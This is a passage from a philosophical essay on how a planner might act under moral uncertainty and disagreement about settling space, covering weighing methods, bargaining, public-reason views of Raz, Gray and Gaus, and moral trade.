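In a parliament of 100 delegates, 50 prefer expansion and 50 prefer a pause. If they all voted for their first choice, they would expect an even chance of either, which is worth 5 to the delegates of both theory 1 and theory 2. If these two groups agree to vote for communities instead, they expect an 80 percent chance of communities and a 20 percent chance of a pause, which is worth 5.6 to the delegates of theory 1 and 7.6 to those of theory 2. Both groups therefore have good reason to make the deal, provided they can hold each other to it, and communities then win with 80 votes.

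The result of Nash bargaining depends on what happens without a deal.

| If there is no deal | Result, choosing among the three options |
|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst score | Communities |
| Humanity pauses | Pause |
| Humanity expands | Expand |

In the first row, communities are the only option that gives every theory more than its worst score. In the second, theories 2 and 3 already have their best outcome, so any change would be worse for them. The same is true of theory 1 in the third row.

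So each of the three options wins under some method, even though the scores and credences stay the same. A planner who says she has weighed all the views tells people very little about what she will do.

### Whose credences, and which theories?

The result can also depend on small differences in credence. If the planner had a credence of 0.43 in theory 1 and 0.27 in theory 3, variance normalisation would favour a pause, by 1.32 to 1.28. She could not find out by experiment whether 0.50 or 0.43 is the right credence in theory 1.

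Methods for moral uncertainty were designed for one person who is unsure. Barrett and Schmidt (2021), in *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, contrast this with the question public reason liberals like Rawls ask, which is what a society should do when its members reasonably disagree. If half the population is certain of theory 1 and the other half is certain of theory 2, nobody is uncertain. A planner who assigns each theory a credence of 0.5 treats the number of people who believe a theory as evidence that it is true. If she uses her own credences instead, she imposes on everyone else her judgment of how likely their views are to be true.

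MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the methods should use the credences people have or the ones they ought to have. The believer is certain of her faith, so if her actual credences count, she should follow it under every method. If the credences she ought to have count, somebody has to tell her how much to doubt God. MacAskill and colleagues think we should all be at least reasonably unsure of our moral views, which is plausible, but the believer rejects it.

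The result also depends on how the theories are divided. Suppose theory 1 comes in two versions, which differ only over how to treat aliens, and the planner gives each a credence of 0.25. Theory 2 is now her favourite, so under My Favourite Theory she should pause, although her view of expansion hasn't changed. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories count as versions of the same one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. By that test, most familiar moral outlooks are many different theories, which gives an advantage to a rival without internal disagreements. Nash bargaining avoids this problem because splitting a theory into two identical copies leaves the product unchanged.

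No method gives weight to a theory the planner leaves out. MacAskill and colleagues consider the suggestion that conscientious people are never moved by some views, such as Nazi ones, and reply that their approach works just as well with the remaining views. It does, but someone must decide which views remain, and that means applying the reasonableness filter again. People in later centuries may also hold views that nobody today could list.

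### Exchange rates between theories

The pause scored 23 because theory 3 gives it 100 points. Within theory 3, that score puts a pause ten times as far above expansion as communities are. It doesn't establish whether a point in theory 3 is worth as much as a point in theory 1. If a theory 3 point were worth less than about a seventh of a theory 1 point, communities would have the highest expected choiceworthiness.

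In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) compares converting value between moral theories to converting money. We can convert dollars into yen without a world currency because there is a market rate, but moral theories have no market. He mentions total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which divides the total by the number of people. If ten billion people each gain one unit, the total rises by ten billion and the average by one. If these units were treated as equal, average utilitarianism would count for almost nothing in most choices, and Gustafsson thinks any other rate seems arbitrary. The simplest rate, one to one, would strongly favour the maximiser, whose view is close to total utilitarianism.

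Variance normalisation sets a rate by formula, but the formula depends on a judgement about fairness. A supporter of theory 3 can object that she thinks this decision will lead to catastrophe, and that rescaling treats it as an ordinary disagreement. After rescaling, the gap between the best and worst options is slightly smaller for theory 3 than for the other two theories.

The formula is also sensitive to options that nobody wants. Suppose a clerk adds a war over the stars to the planner's list. The war scores −100 on theory 1 and 0 on theories 2 and 3, where expansion also scores 0. This greatly increases the variance of the scores on theory 1, so expansion's lead over a pause on that theory almost disappears after rescaling. A pause now wins with 1.16, against 0.60 for communities and 0.11 for expansion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case, in which a charity receives an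 absurd application to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. They suggest measuring the spread only among options that aren't dominated, where an option is dominated if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. This removes the war, but it doesn't help when people disagree about which serious options to list.

One might therefore prefer a method that makes no comparisons between theories, such as My Favourite Theory, but Gustafsson now rejects it because of what can happen when people expect to learn. Suppose a planner has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. If the argument supports theory A, she will choose between a bold option, worth 5 on A and 1 on B, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If it supports B, she will face the same choice with A and B reversed.

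My Favourite Theory tells her to be bold in either case. If A is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument will support A, so always being bold has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always playing safe is worth 4. The same holds if B is true. She therefore follows a plan that is worse according to both theories, and she can know this in advance. Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to variance normalisation and several other methods that avoid comparing units.

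This is a serious objection for anyone who hopes to combine these methods with a long reflection, since people would reflect to find new arguments. A planner can either accept an exchange rate that some people will call arbitrary or use a method that may sometimes fail by every theory's standards at once.

### What happens without a deal?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what will happen if they fail to agree, whereas there usually is one when two firms negotiate. The paper considers several outcomes that could be stipulated instead, including each theory's worst outcome, doing nothing, and a "random dictator" lottery, which gives each theory its favourite option with a probability equal to your credence in it.

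The two sides disagree about what "doing nothing" means, though it sounds like the most neutral option. People who want to launch ships think it means letting them launch, while people who want the stars left alone think it means that nobody goes. This is Raz's problem with baselines, and in the example the result depends on the choice of baseline.

The random dictator would give even chances of expansion and a pause, which is worth 5 to theories 1 and 2 and 50 to theory 3. Communities are worse than this for theory 3, expansion for theory 2, and a pause for theory 1, so none of the three options can win. The full version of the method also allows lotteries between options, but the only lottery at least as good as the random dictator for every theory is the random dictator itself. A method meant to find compromises would therefore choose between expansion and a pause at random, with even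 chances.

Lotteries also change the result when failure means each theory's worst outcome. The formula then recommends about a 75 percent chance of communities and a 25 percent chance of a pause, instead of communities for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are uneasy about this feature. If a donor is torn between two charities, and each theory values every dollar to its preferred charity equally, the formula treats splitting the money as no better than tossing a coin for all of it. Similarly, it could rate dividing the stars equally and tossing a coin for all of them as equally good, though most people who like compromise would much rather divide them.

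The result also depends on which choices are considered together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, while common sense slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. If Jenny considers the choices separately, under Nash bargaining she should toss a coin for each, so she may well kill someone. If she considers them together, the bargaining solution can be to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, since this satisfies each theory's stronger preference.

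A planner who put settlement, medicine and farming on one agenda could therefore get a different plan from one who considered them one at a time. Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same difficulty. Delegates can trade more votes when they consider more decisions together, but considering every future decision at once is too complicated to guide anyone.

### When one theory takes over

In the worked example, theory 3 had a credence of only 0.2 but still determined which option had the highest expected value on the raw scores. It could do so with far less credence if its scores were large enough, which philosophers call fanaticism. For example, if it gave a pause a million points, a credence of one in 100,000 would add 10 to the pause's total, enough to beat the other options.

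Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman called Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. She reads that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. That number is large enough to outweigh even her very small credence in insect suffering, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to insects. The suffering-reducer may welcome this result, but her view could also lose to a theory with higher stakes. Given Bostrom's figures for the number of possible future lives, the maximiser's view could outweigh almost any theory concerned with the present. If the believer's neighbours give any credence to an infinite reward for obedience, its expected value is infinite, and every finite concern becomes irrelevant. Another religion may promise an infinite reward for the opposite behaviour, and then the calculation can't rank the two.

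Variance normalisation prevents a theory from gaining influence simply by raising all its scores, and the parliament gives each theory a fixed number of delegates. Nash bargaining resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness does, but not always. Suppose the planner has 99 percent credence in a theory that scores settlement at 1, restraint at 0 and extinction at −1,000. She has 1 percent credence in another theory, which scores settlement at 0, restraint at 1 and extinction at −1. If failure to agree means extinction, Nash bargaining recommends restraint. The likelier theory has a very weak bargaining position because, by its scores, the difference between settlement and restraint is tiny compared with how much worse extinction would be.

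It isn't clear that a neutral method should stop fanaticism altogether. A cap on how much any theory can matter favours theories with modest stakes. A person who believes that billions of beings might be in agony wants the number of beings to count, and would object to having only as much influence as someone concerned about scenery. Newberry and Ord also report Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is either reckless, too timid about large gains, or inconsistent in its rankings.

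The parliament is inconsistent in this way. Suppose three theories have equal credence. The first ranks expansion first, then communities, then a pause. The second ranks communities first, then a pause, then expansion. The third ranks a pause first, then expansion, then communities. In pairwise votes, expansion beats communities, communities beat a pause, and a pause beats expansion, each by two to one. If the delegates vote on one pair and then put the winner against the remaining option, whoever picks the first pair determines the result.

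### Views that refuse to be weighed

All these methods convert moral views into a form that can be combined with others, and some views are hard to convert. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing dinner and has 20 percent credence in an absolute ban on pork. To calculate expected choiceworthiness, she has to say how much worse it is to break the ban than to cause the death of some clams. Someone who accepts the ban may reject this comparison because the ban rules out pork as an option.

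MacAskill and colleagues try to respect such differences by using different methods for different kinds of theory. If a theory only ranks options, they treat the problem more like an election instead of inventing quantities for the theory. But Nash bargaining only works with theories that evaluate risky options by averaging over their possible outcomes, which excludes a theory on which we should always try to avoid the worst possible outcome. And if most options can't be compared under one theory, then on one interpretation of expected choiceworthiness, even a tiny credence in that theory makes them incomparable overall.

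The believer's objection is more fundamental than measurement. She thinks that treating God's law as a hypothesis with a credence of 0.02 is already disobedience. The moral parliament would give her faith two delegates out of a hundred. They could trade away the Sabbath to win a vote on blasphemy, and she thinks they have no right to bargain over either.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects on secular grounds. On his externalist view, what you ought to do depends on which moral claims are true, and your credences in false ones don't change it. He also finds something fetishistic in caring whether an act is right as such, instead of caring about the people it affects. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Weatherson himself allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or free-riding. If someone is unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice, it seems reasonable for her to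 choose an act that shows only compassion.

This is a good answer to the charge of fetishism, but it doesn't fully answer the externalist's point, which MacAskill and colleagues illustrate with Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps an enslaved man escape although he is convinced that this is wrong. If he had applied any of these methods to his own convictions, he would have turned the man in. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we can judge people both by how well their choices fit their beliefs and by whether they care about what really matters. Both judgements make sense, but the enslaved man has much more reason to care about the second. A planner who follows her credences perfectly can still do terrible things to people whose interests she has wrongly discounted.

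### Uncertainty about the method

A planner who doubts every moral theory should probably doubt the methods for moral uncertainty too, since specialists do. Ord co-wrote both the book that defends expected choiceworthiness and the paper that proposes the parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt developed the bargaining method but tentatively concluded that a form of expected choiceworthiness is better. Gustafsson has abandoned the method he once defended.

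She could assign credences to the methods, perhaps 0.4 to expected choiceworthiness with raw scores, 0.35 to variance normalisation and 0.25 to My Favourite Theory. In the example, the first recommends a pause, the second communities and the third expansion. But she would then need another method to combine them, and she could be unsure about that one too.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone faces an endless regress. People may be able to doubt any particular level, but that doesn't mean they can doubt every level at once, and human minds can't follow more than three or four. The planner could move up the levels until she reaches a rule she doesn't doubt, possibly because she has never thought about it, and follow that rule. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this instruction applies even to people who reject it. The same is true of every alternative, since even "Deal with moral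 uncertainty however you see fit" is an instruction that applies to people who think they shouldn't do as they see fit.

That lets the planner act, but it doesn't make her choice neutral, because she stops at whatever she happens not to doubt and someone else would stop elsewhere. Perry said there is no neutral justification for requiring neutral justifications, and a planner who has to choose a method has much the same problem justifying her choice.

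### Biased, but fairer than the alternative?

Defenders of these methods can admit all this and ask what the planner should do instead. If she acts on theory 1 alone, she chooses expansion, which is the best outcome according to theory 1 and the worst according to the other two. If she chooses communities, the outcome is 70 percent of the way from worst to best according to theories 1 and 2, and 10 percent according to theory 3. A supporter of theory 3 has good reason to object to communities, but would have more reason to object to expansion.

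Weighing can also protect people from a planner's mistakes. Suppose Aristotle had been 90 percent confident that slavery was justified and 10 percent confident that it was a monstrous wrong. Keeping slavery scores 10 on the first view and −1,000 on the second, while giving it up scores 0 on both. If he had acted only on the view he found more likely, he would have kept slavery. But keeping it has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so he should have given it up. The calculation helps only if the planner has some doubt and puts the two views' scores on a suitable common scale.

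In some cases the planner doesn't need an exact method. If one option is worse than another on every theory she takes seriously, she should reject it, and people with almost any outlook could agree. Her credences don't matter then, although her list of theories still does. Sometimes she can also divide what is at stake. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses donors who split their money between charities in proportion to their credence in the moral views that recommend them, and notes that some real philanthropists already do something similar. A planner could divide unclaimed stars this way, but she couldn't divide the decision whether to release a superintelligence.

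This defence seems right but incomplete. A judge with some unavoidable bias may still be fairer than a litigant who decides his own case, and a planner who publishes her credences, scores and method at least lets critics see where she has favoured one side. However, she gives rival views only a share of her own deliberation. The share given to the believer's faith depends on how plausible the planner finds it, not on how many people hold it. Believers may prefer to negotiate for themselves, because they could then refuse a deal, whereas a theory in the planner's deliberation cannot.

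## How can people plan together if no plan is neutral?

Believers who want to negotiate for themselves still need terms for doing so, as does everyone else who would live under the plan. Philosophers have proposed at least four ways to proceed when no terms are fully neutral. Most of these philosophers were writing about states, so we have to infer what they would say about the far future.

A good test case is whether to allow permanent settlements beyond Earth before 2100. Some people alive today want to raise families on Mars, and most of them will be dead by 2100. The maximiser wants settlement too, but she can wait. The believer wants room kept for her people until they are ready, and the suffering-reducer fears that settlers will take factory farms with them. Preservationists want other worlds left as they are.

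### Defending autonomy openly

Perfectionist liberals reject neutrality because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* notes, it would stop governments from promoting a good human life. Raz, the best known of them, thinks that a good life in a modern society has to be autonomous. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. The man has enough food and can decide whether to eat now or later, but he never has a choice that matters. Raz concludes that autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options and that governments should help provide them.

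A child born on a Martian base of 200 people would be rather like the man in the pit. She could work on the air supply or in the greenhouse, and if she had grown up in low gravity, she might never be able to live on Earth. A follower of Raz could therefore let adults go but forbid them to have children there until the colony offered a reasonable choice of lives. The emigrants would object because they want to start families while they are young.

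The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't need a neutral justification for neutrality, which Perry thought impossible. Its defenders claim that autonomy is good, and critics can dispute that directly. The approach also takes account of the child, who isn't yet alive to demand anything.

The believer rejects it because she thinks a good life is an obedient one. Raz accepts that his principles would in theory support absorbing communities that deny their members autonomy, but he urges caution because people removed from their community may be unable to live a normal life. The believer could also borrow his reasoning and argue that if governments may promote good lives, a government of believers on Mars may promote obedience to God. Raz could answer that the believers are wrong about what is good. He may be right, but that answer gives the two governments no way to share a planet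 while they disagree.

### Peace without shared principles

The British philosopher John Gray starts from that disagreement. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that liberals have pursued two different projects. Locke and Kant wanted a universal regime based on principles that everyone should accept. Hobbes and Hume wanted terms of peace. Gray calls this second project "a project of coexistence that can be pursued in many regimes" (quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *Gray on the Two Faces of Liberalism*). He prefers it to the first and calls its aim a modus vivendi. According to the Hoover Institution, he bases it on value-pluralism, the idea that there are many human goods and some can't be compared in value. If neither a monk's life nor an explorer's is better than the other, nobody has grounds for imposing either on everyone.

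An advantage of Gray's approach is that groups don't have to pass a test of reasonableness to take part. The believer can sign a treaty with people she thinks are damned if both sides prefer it to fighting.

Any agreement on settling Mars would probably suit those who can launch ships or shoot them down. Two powers with rockets might each take half of Mars and promise to stay out of the other half. The believer would get land only if her people had something the powers wanted, such as a good launch site. The preservationists would get nothing unless they could make trouble for the powers.

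Rawls worried that a truce lasts only as long as the balance of forces behind it. Here, a treaty's results could also outlast that balance. People can renegotiate the treaty when power shifts, but they can't easily move a Martian city of a million. A group that happens to be weak during the twenty years when others write the treaty could permanently lose its chance.

Critics also doubt that Gray has escaped the problem he finds in Rawls. Hausheer points out in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism* that a member of a warrior class might rather dominate, or die fighting, than coexist. Even peaceful groups disagree about what coexistence allows, because what one group considers normal life, another may consider an intrusion. Settlers who light up the night side of the Moon might think they are bothering nobody, while people on Earth who pray by moonlight might disagree. Value-pluralism is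 also itself a disputed view of the good, and the believer rejects it, so she could accept the treaty but not Gray's reason for wanting one.

Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, objected that under modern conditions any half-decent modus vivendi will look more liberal than Gray supposes. This seems right if "half-decent" means that groups are safe from one another and people are also safe within their own group. But Gray hasn't moved towards liberalism. Gardels, in *What Comes After Liberalism*, reports that Gray now envisions a new Middle Ages of plural jurisdictions with clashing ideas of the good life.

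### A reason of one's own

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus asked for more than a truce but less than shared principles. He held that a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it, though their reasons can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a convergence view and compares it to a market, where one person has apples, another has bananas, and each has her own reason to swap. Religious reasons can count, because other people only have to see that they are reasons for the believer by her own standards. The more common consensus view requires reasons that everyone could share.

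Gaus also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with others. If some people have sufficient reason to reject a law, they remain free to do what it would have forbidden. Critics reply that few laws would survive, because in a diverse society somebody has a good reason to reject almost any law. Gaus answers that people should compare a rule with having no rule on the subject, which is usually worse for everyone than a rule they merely dislike.

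Suppose that without a rule anyone may fly to Mars, but nobody will protect a settler's land from later arrivals.

| Proposed rule | Who has reason to prefer no rule |
|---|---|
| Whoever arrives first owns the land, and others must keep out | The believer, the preservationists |
| Each group gets a share, with a ban on cruelty to animals | Nobody |
| No settlement before 2100 | The emigrants |

A proposal to divide the land into shares would pass. The emigrants would get less land than they wanted, but others would respect their claim to it. The preservationists could at least leave their own share empty.

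This result is attractive, but it depends on the emigrants needing other people's protection. If they could defend Mars themselves, they would do better with no rule and could veto the shares. The preservationists would then complain that Gaus's burden of proof favours people who want to act over people who want something left alone. A partial answer is that a settler who fences off a valley also coerces anyone she keeps out, so she owes them a justification too. That would justify opposing her fence, but it would not justify opposing her flight to Mars.

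Somebody must also decide what reasons people have. Gaus asked what people would accept with adequate information and reasoning, rather than relying on what they say, because they may be confused or badly informed. A religious believer may suspect that a philosopher will imagine the well-informed version of her as less devout. Defenders of such views also tend to leave future generations out of the public whose acceptance counts. That is a serious omission when the settlement is permanent.

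### Making plans less biased

Others stop looking for a justification that everyone accepts and try to reduce bias instead. Raz, though a critic of neutrality, wrote that it "can be a matter of degree". Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) build on that remark in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, proposing eight ways for AI developers to approximate political neutrality. For example, a model could refuse a political question, set out all the reasonable views, or answer it and label the answer's bias. Developers could also offer users models with different leanings.

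A planner could do much the same for Mars by commissioning rival plans and publishing a list of who would lose under each. Refusing to decide wouldn't help, because the people with rockets would go anyway.

The best argument for this approach is that people can often tell which plan is less partisan, as they can with the two school curricula. The main difficulty is choosing a measure. A planner could, for example, score each plan by how much two groups would get of what they want.

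| Plan | Emigrants | Preservationists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Settle anywhere | 90 | 10 |
| Settle a tenth of Mars and leave the rest alone | 60 | 50 |
| Ban settlers but let robots mine everywhere | 10 | 10 |

The robot mines are perfectly neutral if neutrality is measured by the gap between the two groups' scores, but both groups prefer the second plan. So the planner should first discard any plan when there is another that everyone prefers. Of the plans that remain, settling a tenth of Mars has the smallest gap. But a preservationist who thinks a single town ruins the planet would score that plan at 5, and the planner can't tell whether he means it or is exaggerating to get a better deal.

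Tests on language models show that each technique has a drawback. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Fisher and colleagues evaluated nine models on 7,314 political queries. Refusals scored 100 percent for safety but poorly for usefulness, while answers that set out many views were fair but risked overloading the reader. Labels have limits too, since a biased answer may still influence people who know it is biased. Similarly, the preservationists might appreciate being told frankly that the plan favours settlers, but they would still lose a tenth of Mars.

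### Trading across moral views

All four approaches leave room for people to improve a plan by bargaining. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and she wouldn't have given that much just to reduce poverty, but both think the deal makes the world better.

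Direct opponents can trade too. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control, their donations roughly cancel out, so they would both prefer to give the money to Oxfam. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to let Democrats and Republicans redirect their political donations this way, but it closed before any trades happened, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

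Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, applies the idea to the whole universe. It argues that most people probably won't converge on the correct moral view, even with superintelligent advisers, but that a minority might, and could then trade with everyone else. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1 percent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 percent.

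The gains can be very large when people want different amounts of resources. Homebodies, for example, want a rich and happy civilisation near the Sun and care little about the rest of space. One percent of all resources gives them 98 points out of 100. The maximiser values each percent equally, so she gets one point for each.

| Arrangement | Homebodies | Maximiser |
|---|---:|---:|
| Homebodies get 1 percent, the maximiser 99 percent | 98 | 99 |
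| Each gets half | 99 | 50 |
| They toss a coin for everything | 50 on average | 50 on average |

The first split gives both sides nearly everything they want, while the coin toss gives each an even chance of ending up with nothing. The split is far better for both because the homebodies barely value anything after the first percent.

Two groups can sometimes use the same resources. Forethought suggests that people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might create beings who have both. The suffering-reducer could similarly ask for humane rules on how the maximiser uses her 99 percent. If those rules reduced what the maximiser could do with it by a fiftieth, she would still get about 97 points, and the suffering-reducer would have much less to fear.

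Similar values don't always make trade easier. Two groups who each want the whole universe to worship a different god have almost nothing to exchange, while either could easily trade with someone who mainly cares about forests. Two groups who both want to maximise flourishing but disagree about what a flourishing life is would have the same problem, because they would compete for every star.

### What the bargain assumes

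The split also depends on what each side would have without a deal. If the alternative is the coin toss, both gain. If each side already owns half, the homebodies would lose a point by accepting 1 percent, so they would want something in return, and the maximiser could compensate them well out of the 49 points she gains. But if only the maximiser has ships and can take everything, she has no reason of her own to give up even 1 percent. The homebodies could then lose nearly everything they want, although she could satisfy them by giving up a single point.

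Voting doesn't guarantee the split either. A majority of homebodies who found distant colonies slightly distasteful could ban them, gaining almost nothing while the maximiser lost nearly everything. Timing also matters, because people may be harder to satisfy once they are very rich. Forethought points out that they may then value each further gain in proportion to its size.

People must also be willing to trade what they value. The believer may exchange land for land, but she won't allow blasphemy in her town in return for a second planet. Ord mentions that a special currency for moral services might ease people's discomfort about exchanging sacred things for ordinary ones. Such a currency wouldn't help the believer, because she objects to trading away God's law for anything.

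Each side also needs to trust the other. Victoria has to check that Paul has given up meat, which is hard, and she also has to believe that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts enforceable, which would help much more with the first problem than the second. If the emigrants promise to stay away from Jupiter's moons in exchange for a town on Mars, the preservationists can watch Jupiter to check that the promise is kept, but that won't show them whether the emigrants would have gone there without the deal.

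This uncertainty makes it hard to distinguish an offer from a threat. A man who enjoys meat and accepts money to give it up is trading, but one who starts eating meat to get paid to stop is closer to a blackmailer. Ord thinks such incentives won't make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse. That works when the person who cares about the harm makes the offer, but a blackmailer can demand payment without waiting for one.

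The suffering-reducer has the most to fear from threats. Suppose that, by her standards, resources used to cause misery do 100 times as much harm as the same resources would do good if used to support happy lives. Someone who controls 1 percent of the universe could threaten to fill that share with misery, which would outweigh all the good that everyone else could do with the other 99 percent (100 points of harm against 99 of good). She therefore has reason to give him almost anything he demands, but giving in would encourage others to make similar threats. People could agree to outlaw such threats before they trade, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a law that reliably stopped them, or that such a law would last.

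Finally, a deal is an improvement only by the standards of the people who make it. Chickens can't organise or go on strike, and Forethought warns that designers could make digital minds that never complain about serving us. People who care about these beings can bargain for them, as Victoria did, but the protection they buy depends on how much they can pay, not on how much the animals suffer. If they all went bankrupt, the chickens would suffer just as much and no one would bargain for them.

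People who will be born on Mars can't take part in the bargain either, although they will live with it the longest. The parties could appoint trustees for them, but the trustees would have to guess what those people will value, which depends partly on who settles Mars. The believer's trustee would want them brought up under God's law, the maximiser's would want as many of them as possible, and a follower of Raz would want them to have a way to leave.
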